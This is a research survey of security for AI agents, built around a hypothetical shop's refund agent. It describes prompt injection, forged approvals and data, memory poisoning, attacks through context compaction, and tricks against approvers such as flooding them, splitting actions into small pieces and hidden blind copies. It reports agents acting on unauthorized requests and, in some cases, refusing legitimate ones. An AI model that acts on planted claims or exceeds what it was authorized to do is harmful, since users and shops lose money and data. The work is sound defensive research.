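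Two classifiers had AUROC scores between 0.43 and 0.59 on these emails. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign email. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, so these two could barely tell the attacks from the benign emails.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found a similar weakness with attacks that forge data instead of giving instructions. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detected 34.9% of 935 planted instructions but none of 108 forged-data attacks.

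Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also compared LLaMA-3.3-70B with SecAlign-70B, which has extra training to ignore instructions in outside text. They conclude that current safety training may make agents both less useful and less secure. Usefulness may fall because an invitation to reply looks like an outside instruction, so a model trained to ignore such instructions may ignore it even when the user has asked it to send replies. The false clearance is a statement, not an instruction, so the same training may not lead the model to ignore it.

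These results are good evidence against relying on a filter that reads only the email, but weaker evidence for the impossibility argument, because the user's request also differs between the two versions. The agent has access to that request, and so would a check like SARA's, which could block the agent from sending anything when the user wanted only a summary. The theorem doesn't apply here because the request distinguishes the two situations.

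In 96.7% of the 150 scenarios in a separate red-team test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an email the user hadn't authorized. That is a serious failure of the model's judgement, but here too a fixed rule outside the model could have withheld the email tool.

### When permission for one request covers another

Two further experiments involved no deception. In the first, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email contains two requests. The user has authorized the first, such as creating a ticket, but not the second, which is to send something to a person outside the organization. The table shows how often each model sent the outside message:

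| Model | User described only what was allowed | User also said outside messages need sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

The models usually completed the authorized request in both conditions. One added sentence from the user prevented most of the violations, so this failure is much easier to fix than a forged approval. But the sentence helps only if the user thinks to write it, and people tend to delegate casually.

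The other experiment tested whether past requests help an agent work out what a casual delegation covers. In each of 300 scenarios, a user let the agent handle certain requests from a particular person, who later asked for something the user hadn't allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these unauthorized requests when it had no history with the person, but 7.0% after up to ten legitimate requests. The rate fell from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. All three still carried out more than 90% of the requests the user had allowed.

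Context can make an agent safer without making it less useful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker could also exploit context by behaving well at first to shape what the agent later treats as normal.

### Checking the claim somewhere else

The coat refund stops being a hard case if the shop keeps a list of approved exceptions that only managers can edit. The agent looks up the order and finds no matching entry if the claim is false. A signed message from the manager or a phone call would also supply the missing fact. In the theorem's terms, the agent no longer has the same information in both situations.

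*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* proposes turning the norms of contextual integrity into checks that run outside the model. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) calls for a system to check at every step who issued a command, whether the task is sanctioned, whether the action serves the task, and whether the data may go where the action would send it. Two messages with identical wording can then get different answers, because the decision depends on these checks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend a similar design, in which a model reasons about context and another layer verifies claims against the facts. They differ from these proposals mainly in how much they expect verification to cover.

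An agent can sometimes check a request against records it already has. In *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent rejected an emailed change because it contradicted five configuration files that agreed with one another. The researchers had to redesign their attacks several times before they worked consistently, so the comparison made attacks harder but didn't stop them all.

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic version. It records what led to each piece of text entering the conversation and labels passages as benign or anomalous. If a bill demands an extra payment "per compliance policy", ARGUS treats the phrase as unsupported unless the agent has retrieved a relevant policy from a trusted source. The agent can take an action that changes something only if benign passages alone justify it and it stays within the user's task.

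Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 320 attacks written to fit the task at hand, with GPT-4o mini as both the agent and the checker. ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 87.5% of tasks with ARGUS and 92.5% without it, a difference of two tasks out of 40. The attacks included invented conditions, the category closest to the shop's false approval. These succeeded 47.5% of the time when the researchers removed the step that labels passages, and no more than 7.5% of the time with the full system.

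The researchers then gave the attackers ARGUS's full design and a record of how it had blocked each attack. The rewritten attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, or about 19 times, up from 12. This result is encouraging, but each attack got only one final rewrite, and a persistent attacker would keep trying.

### What a signature proves

Even a genuine signature from a manager doesn't prove that the approval was justified or is still in force. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* using pairs of simulated situations. In one pair, the agent is told in both situations that someone has approved a $100 expense, but the official record, which the agent can't see, supports the claim in only one.

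In one experiment, adding authenticated delegation to the claim made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super more likely to choose the protected action, by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false and by a similar amount when it was true. The models became more willing to act on the claim without getting better at telling whether it was true.

Checking the proof outside the model worked much better against invalid approvals. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of cases. The tool carried out none of these requests, which was guaranteed because fixed code checked every proof. The check still accepted a false claim if it had a valid signature from a compromised signer.

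Requiring more signatures makes that harder. Zhu and colleagues define an action's "authority cut" as the size of the smallest group that can approve it:

κ = min |Q|, over all groups Q that the policy accepts

If one manager's signature is enough, κ is 1. If the policy requires signatures from any two of three managers, κ is 2, and an attacker has to compromise two of them. This assumes that the managers control their keys separately and that honest managers don't sign claims they haven't checked.

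Requiring the extra signature may also block legitimate work. In one experiment with a two-of-three rule, Claude acted on only 0.8% of the true claims. In another, Llama acted on all the true claims, but the researchers had chosen it partly because it followed the policy in a pilot.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, found a similar limit with agents that delete files. An external monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. But when a program with a valid token made the request, the agent deleted files within the token's scope in 31 of 42 trials. The token established that deletion was permitted in that location but didn't establish whether anyone had a good reason for it.

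Few agents can offer even this much proof. *HDP* (2026) cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests.

### Models that have the facts and don't use them

Looking up the facts helps only if the result determines the decision. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models written criteria and a verified fact sheet, then had them approve or deny refunds, insurance claims and similar requests. In 130 of the cases, the fact sheet showed that one required item was missing, so the right answer was to deny the request. The customer then claimed to have the item.

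In one case, a customer filed a claim for a broken stand mixer and 12 plates, with no proof of ownership on file. Claude Haiku 5.5 denied the claim. The customer replied that a receipt was attached, though none was, and the model approved the claim. When the researchers put the same words in the original request, the model denied the claim.

The researchers put the same claim either inside the request or in a separate message sent after a neutral reply of "Noted." Models approved the separate-message version more often in six of seven combinations of model and reasoning setting, by up to 43 percentage points. Four of those gaps held up when the researchers repeated the test. Seed-2.0-Mini also accepted a forged approval from a supervisor in 42.1% of cases when it used reasoning. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model in the study, approved none of the requests it should have denied.

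Telling the models that everything a customer writes is unverified lowered the approval rate for follow-ups to a denial to 5.2% or less in three of the four model families. But Haiku also became less likely to approve requests when the fact sheet did confirm the missing item. Without reasoning, its approval rate for these fell from 86.2% to 76.7%. Yao and colleagues recommend sending new evidence through a verification system that updates the fact sheet, so that a receipt counts only after something other than the customer's message has confirmed it.

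Agents can also drop the warning that a claim is unverified when they pass information along. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested models that decide whether to approve another agent's action. Removing the words that marked an authorization as unverified raised approval of risky actions from 5% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5 14B.

A claim's unverified status can be lost without an attacker removing it. When Hu had five models compress notes for storage in memory, the models dropped that status in 36% to 90% of cases. Instructing the approving models to reject unverified claims was unreliable, because some still approved them and others began to refuse legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim, so that no model has to repeat it.

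### Facts with a record and facts without one

How far the impossibility argument reaches depends on whether the facts that justify an action can be verified outside the conversation. For the shop, the answer varies by claim:

| Claim in a message | Independent check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel has come back | The warehouse's record | Little, if the shop already scans returns |
| A manager approved an exception | The approvals list | Managers must record every exception |
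| A supplier has a new bank account | A call to the number already on file | Staff time and a delay |
| This message is from a partner company | A signature | Both companies must manage keys |
| A client will leave without an answer today | Usually only the user's judgement | An interruption |

The shop can also change the rule to depend on something easier to check. If the rule is "refund if the approval is on the list" instead of "refund if a manager approved it," the agent only has to look up the approval, not find out what happened. The agent would still at first refuse an honest customer whose manager forgot to record the approval, but the manager could fix that in a minute. The theorem applies to a given rule, so it doesn't rule out choosing a better one.

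*Standing, Not Truth* (2026) suggests another question that may be easier to answer, namely who is entitled to make a particular claim. Its example is a software registry, which already records who published each entry but doesn't connect this to the claims in the entry. The shop could similarly accept a customer's word on whether the coat fits but not on what a manager decided. It could do this without investigating the manager's decision.

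Refusing whatever can't be verified can also harm users. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a user asks an agent to secure a rental apartment, and the letting agency's agent demands biometric identification and a full bank history. A security monitor correctly stops the exchange, but the user still has no apartment. Attackers can also exploit this caution. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that false warnings in untrusted text can make agents withhold legitimate actions, and that prompts telling agents to put caution first can make this worse. Verifying the source of a warning helped agents finish more tasks, but this check had limits against forged evidence.

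Cases are hardest when the norm itself is unclear. *Privacy Conductor* describes research that derives norms from legislation or from surveys of what people consider appropriate. But a survey of the public can't show whether a particular user would want the agent to answer a particular client. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports disagreement over whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity for agents, partly because one instruction can set off actions across several services with different norms.

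Refunds, payments and changes to access usually leave records that a company can check, so the argument is weakest where a single mistake can be most expensive. It is much stronger for an assistant that answers email, since many of its decisions depend on what the user would want, which often only the user can say. None of these studies measures what share of an agent's consequential actions can be checked against records and what share depends on the user's wishes.

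## Harm from several permitted steps, and what approvals, limits and logs can do

Checking a refund against the shop's records can show whether that refund is legitimate, but not how many refunds the shop has already made that day. Suppose an attacker opens 40 tickets, each with a story convincing enough to get £200. The refund service accepts every refund because none exceeds its £200 limit, and the shop loses £8,000.

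A daily total of £1,000 would stop the sixth refund, because the first five use it up. The service then allows a refund of *a* pounds only if

a ≤ 200 and S + a ≤ 1,000

where S is the amount the agent has already refunded that day. The service has to update S before it pays, or two refunds that arrive together could both count as the fifth.

A patient attacker could still take the full £8,000 over eight days, at £1,000 a day, unless someone looked into why the shop kept reaching its limit. The attacker would also use up the allowance for honest customers, so an employee would have to handle their refunds. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) lists 12 attacks on approval systems, including a related one called "threshold splitting", in which the agent divides an action into pieces too small to need approval.

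### Why information is harder to cap than money

Two refunds of £200 cost the shop twice as much as one, but the harm from disclosing information depends on which details the attacker can combine. In the slow leak (case C), telling the attacker the delivery address twice does no more harm than telling them once, while the address and the contents of the parcel together may be much more useful than either alone. The shop could record what it has disclosed about each order and send the ticket to an employee after disclosing a second kind of detail. It would have to count by order rather than by sender, because the attacker can write from several addresses. Honest customers with a late parcel also ask several questions, so some of them would have to wait.

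Preventing harm from several permitted steps is the requirement that no mechanism fully covered in the September 2026 review by Surapani and colleagues. Eight of the ten families of mechanisms they reviewed did not address it, and the other two, information-flow control and signed provenance records, addressed it partially. In one of their examples, an assistant combines a calendar, location data, emails and contacts, and infers a relationship that none of those sources disclosed. Labels like those in Fides would apply each source's restrictions to the inferred fact, but that fact may need a stricter restriction than any of the sources.

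*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) addresses an easier version of the problem, in which the user has said in advance what data must not be sent out. For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the filename is unremarkable.

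Their monitor, like PACT, tracks where data came from across steps, so it treats the new file as derived from raw rows. Sending that file breaks the user's restriction. If the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown", and the version they tested blocks those calls too. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. With one agent, it reduced the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. It would be less effective against the shop's slow leak, because the shop never specified which combination of answers was forbidden.

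### Authority that changes over time

A permission can also become wrong while the agent is working. Surapani and colleagues call this "authorization decay" and point out that a call may be valid as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth. By then, the user may have changed the instructions, or the task may be finished. Short-lived tokens help only partly, because they expire after a set time, whether or not the task is over.

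Agents can treat text in memory as having authority that nobody gave it, as with the planted note in case D. In the four-agent test by Safin and colleagues, forged approvals spread through the agents' shared memory. The researchers put the approvals there themselves, so the test measured what happens after memory is poisoned, not how often an outsider could poison it. In each of three runs, all 24 unsafe tasks went ahead without an outside authorization check, and none did with one.

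In the same study, the genuine reviewer blocked 49.1% of legitimate tasks when a document contained a false approval. Adding a model that removed such claims before the reviewer read the text lowered this share to 7.4%. However, the reviewer then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, perhaps because the false claims had made it suspicious. The outside policy check also stopped those unsafe actions.

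### Payments authorized by a summary

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the host program has a model summarize the earlier conversation and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In every one, the host program inserted the summary as a user message.

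Compacting an agent's context into a summary undermines defences that base the agent's permissions on the user's request. Progent, for example, has a model write a list of permitted tools and arguments, then blocks every other call. In the paper's example, a user asks how much they spent in March, and a transaction record contains a planted instruction to pay the attacker. Progent initially blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the payment as unfinished work, and Progent treats the summary as the user's request and permits one transfer to the attacker's account.

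Progent's new policy depended on whether the summary was a user message or was labelled as tool output. In a banking test, the policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs when the summary was a user message, and in none of 28 runs when the same text was labelled as tool output.

When newer models wrote summaries, they were good at flagging planted instructions but much worse at flagging planted data. In another test, a user gave the agent their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice contained a different account number and no instructions. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91%. When a stronger model wrote the policy, it allowed the payment in 59% of cases. Policies written from the user's own messages never allowed the payment.

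These figures come from a version of Progent that the researchers changed to write a new policy for each request. Progent normally writes one policy at the start of a session, before any summary exists, which avoids this attack. But with that fixed policy, the agent completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with the changed version.

Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any authorizer that reads text without knowing who wrote it:

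p(accepts a legitimate record) − p(accepts a forged record) ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how well the two kinds of text can be told apart, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable. If TV is 0.1, an authorizer that accepts 90% of genuine account numbers must accept at least 80% of forged ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe the case where TV is 0, in which the true and false claims look the same.

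Their remedy is to give the agent and the authorizer different text. Software marks each user message with an authentication code when it arrives and copies it unchanged through every compaction. The agent still works from the summary, but the authorizer gets either the complete list of the user's messages, in order, or nothing. A list missing the user's cancellation would restore a permission the user had withdrawn.

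In 40 attacked runs with the summary as a user message, seven of the attacker's actions succeeded without this gate and none with it. The gate took less than half a millisecond per request. The runs were replays of benchmark sessions, and nobody has yet built the gate into a commercial agent. The gate also doesn't help when the user relies on a document to supply a detail, so an altered bill would still get through.

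OpenAI made a simpler change in October 2026, when Codex's reviewing model began to attribute summaries to the assistant. When the researchers added a false payment request to the summary, the reviewer approved 5 of 33 attacker calls before the change and none after it. However, an imitation of this filter failed when attackers could write to a file that the host program later read back as user messages.

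### How well people review requests

A person can supply facts that no record contains, such as whether a client is about to leave. But people who approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do engage with some requests.

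In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers saw a prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and they might have been more careful otherwise. Still, the decline over a session is hard to attribute to the test environment alone.

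The figures also show that a tired reviewer adds little to a classifier. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Smaller studies have similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may reflect habit or fatigue.

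Better approval prompts can help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
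| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The last screen did better than the log, but after statistical adjustment the difference ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so it may be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Reviewers at work would probably do worse because they see far fewer attacks and so have less reason to expect one.

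The fuller screens also took about twice as long as the short description. At these speeds, 50 requests would take 14 minutes with the first screen and 28 with the last. Adding more detail to every prompt makes people more likely to skip it, so a company also needs to ask for approval less often.

### Approving the exact call

An approval should cover one specific action. European payment rules already require this for remote payments. The code that authorizes a payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, the payer must be shown both, and changing either invalidates the code.

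Kodathala and colleagues apply the same rule to agents. Their gateway, which the agent can't alter, turns a proposed tool call into a standard description and creates the approval screen from it. The user's phone signs a digital fingerprint of the description, and the gateway then runs only the stored call. Any explanation the agent adds appears in a box marked as untrusted.

In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the hijacked agent added a blind copy to the attacker. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the request when they saw the agent's description, which left out the blind copy, and all 15 refused it when the gateway's screen showed both recipients. Across all the attacks in this part of the study, the models caught 30% with the agent's description and 98% with the gateway's screen. They also refused 16% of harmless requests,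 mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so these figures don't measure how often a person would notice the second recipient.

This design would address the incomplete approval (case E), but it does less against repeated requests. An agent that flooded a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. None of the seven agent systems tested for flooding limited it within a run. In four of the eight systems tested for changes made after approval, the call that ran could differ from the one the user had approved.

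### When an approved command does more than it says

Even an exact description of a call can leave out what the call will do. A developer who approves "npm run build" sees the exact command, but the command then runs scripts from the project, and one of those may download something from the internet. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for an approval record that names the command correctly but omits an effect of running it. This omission can happen without an attacker, but someone who controls the script can use it to hide a harmful step.

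One study compared 111 approval records with logs of what happened next, using six broad kinds of effect, such as changing files or using the network. In 40 cases, the approval record left out at least one kind of effect that appeared in the log. Accounting for the command's usual effects reduced this to 17 cases, and also reading the project's configuration files reduced it to 13.

The researchers then predicted effects before execution and added them to the approval record. Across 17 workflows, the number of missing effects fell from 10 to 3. But the policy they tested required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, often when the command did nothing beyond what the original record covered. A stricter rule for when to ask again would have reduced this to 7 of 18, but left two of seven incomplete records without a further check. Extra requests meant to fix incomplete approvals can therefore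 cause fatigue, which makes approvals unreliable.

The shop has less of this problem because its refund tool does one fixed thing. Coding agents are much more exposed to it because their work includes running other people's scripts.

### Limiting the damage after a hijack

Other measures are designed for cases where an attacker already controls the agent. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes several in a system for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Each agent runs in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. A separate program holds the passwords and keys and adds them to the agent's requests, so a hijacked agent can misuse a connection but can't steal the key. An earlier audit had found 12 keys in one agent's settings file.

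Each agent can connect only to approved addresses, which blocks direct transfers to an attacker's server. But some agents' lists include GitHub, where an attacker can have an account. The EchoLeak attack got around a similar list by relaying data through an approved Microsoft service.

The sandbox added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is negligible compared with the model's response time of half a second or more. Staff time may be a larger burden. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Maiti assessed his own system by matching 11 known attack patterns to its controls, which is weaker evidence than attacking it.

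Surapani and colleagues recommend separating reading from writing. An agent that has read untrusted text in a session should need fresh authorization before it changes anything. The shop could have one session read the ticket and fill in a short form, and a second session issue the refund from the form. A request in the ticket to copy in a colleague would not reach the second session because the form would have no field for it, but a false account number still could.

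Delaying actions or making them reversible gives people time to correct mistakes. The shop could hold refunds to new accounts for 24 hours and notify the customer at the address already on file. But some actions cannot be undone. In August 2026, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reported that an AI assistant booking gym classes had removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help people decide which prompts need the most attention.

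Once someone notices the problem, revoking the agent's credentials stops further calls. According to Surapani and colleagues, extending revocation to sub-agents, stored data and calls already waiting is still an open problem.

Logs help people notice the problem and work out what happened. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording the task, the chain of authority, the arguments, the result and the policy decision for each call, in storage that the agent can't alter. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime that keeps such records in a form developers can replay, though the runtime offers no formal guarantee of safety. A signed log can link an action to the person whose key approved the task, but it doesn't prove that the person intended that action. A complete log also contains a lot of personal data and becomes a target for attackers.

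In the shop, these measures would help with different cases:

| Measure | Cases it helps with | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Email only to addresses on file | C, E, F (impostor) | Customers who have changed address |
| Sandbox | None of the six | They all use permitted tools |
| Separate reading and writing sessions | D, E | False details in the form (A, B) |
| Daily refund total | A, B, D, F (overstepping agent) | Thefts below the total, and leaks |
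| 24-hour hold with notice to the customer | A, D | A dishonest customer won't object (B) |
| Approval of the exact call | E, and A or B if the approver checks the records | Fatigue |
| Revocation | Later steps in any case | Whatever has already happened |
| Log traceable to a person | All six, afterwards | Prevents nothing by itself |

The sandbox matters far more for an agent that runs code. The daily limit on total refunds reduces losses in four cases, but it doesn't determine whether any of the refunds is legitimate.

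### What official guidance recommends

Government advice emphasizes limiting damage. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five other cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on adopting agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarizes the advice as deploying agents incrementally, limiting them to low-risk tasks, and using strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring and human oversight. In July, the Directorate also mentioned logging actions and outcomes, and ways to interrupt or halt an agent. Under this advice, the shop should probably have started by letting its agent draft refunds for an employee to issue.

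NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before the agent resumes work. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines an incident as significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, which covers the overstepping agent in case F but not a hijack.

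NIST's draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) discusses how to prevent attacks and manage their consequences. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks against agents and is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

### Prevent the hijack or limit its effects?

The value of working on limits is easiest to show with money. If 0.5% of attacks succeed and each success takes £200, 2,000 attempts in a day would cost the shop £2,000 on average. Halving the success rate would reduce this to £1,000, but the attacker could cancel the improvement by doubling the attempts. A daily limit of £1,000 caps the loss however many attempts there are. It also caps the loss from an agent that misunderstands its supervisor, which training against planted instructions might not do.

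Prevention matters more when nobody can undo the harm. The shop can't recall a customer's address once an attacker has it. It could expose fewer customers by letting the agent open only one customer's record per ticket, but the damage to that customer would be the same. Limits also affect honest people. A 24-hour hold delays every refund to a new account, while a model that resists attacks better needn't delay any.

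Surapani and colleagues lean towards limits, because the severity of a hijack depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, not on how clever the attack is. They also note that no standard benchmark scores defences by how much authority an attacker could reach. An attack success rate counts a stolen £60 refund and a stolen customer database as one success each, so a company can't use it to tell which of the two approaches would prevent greater losses.
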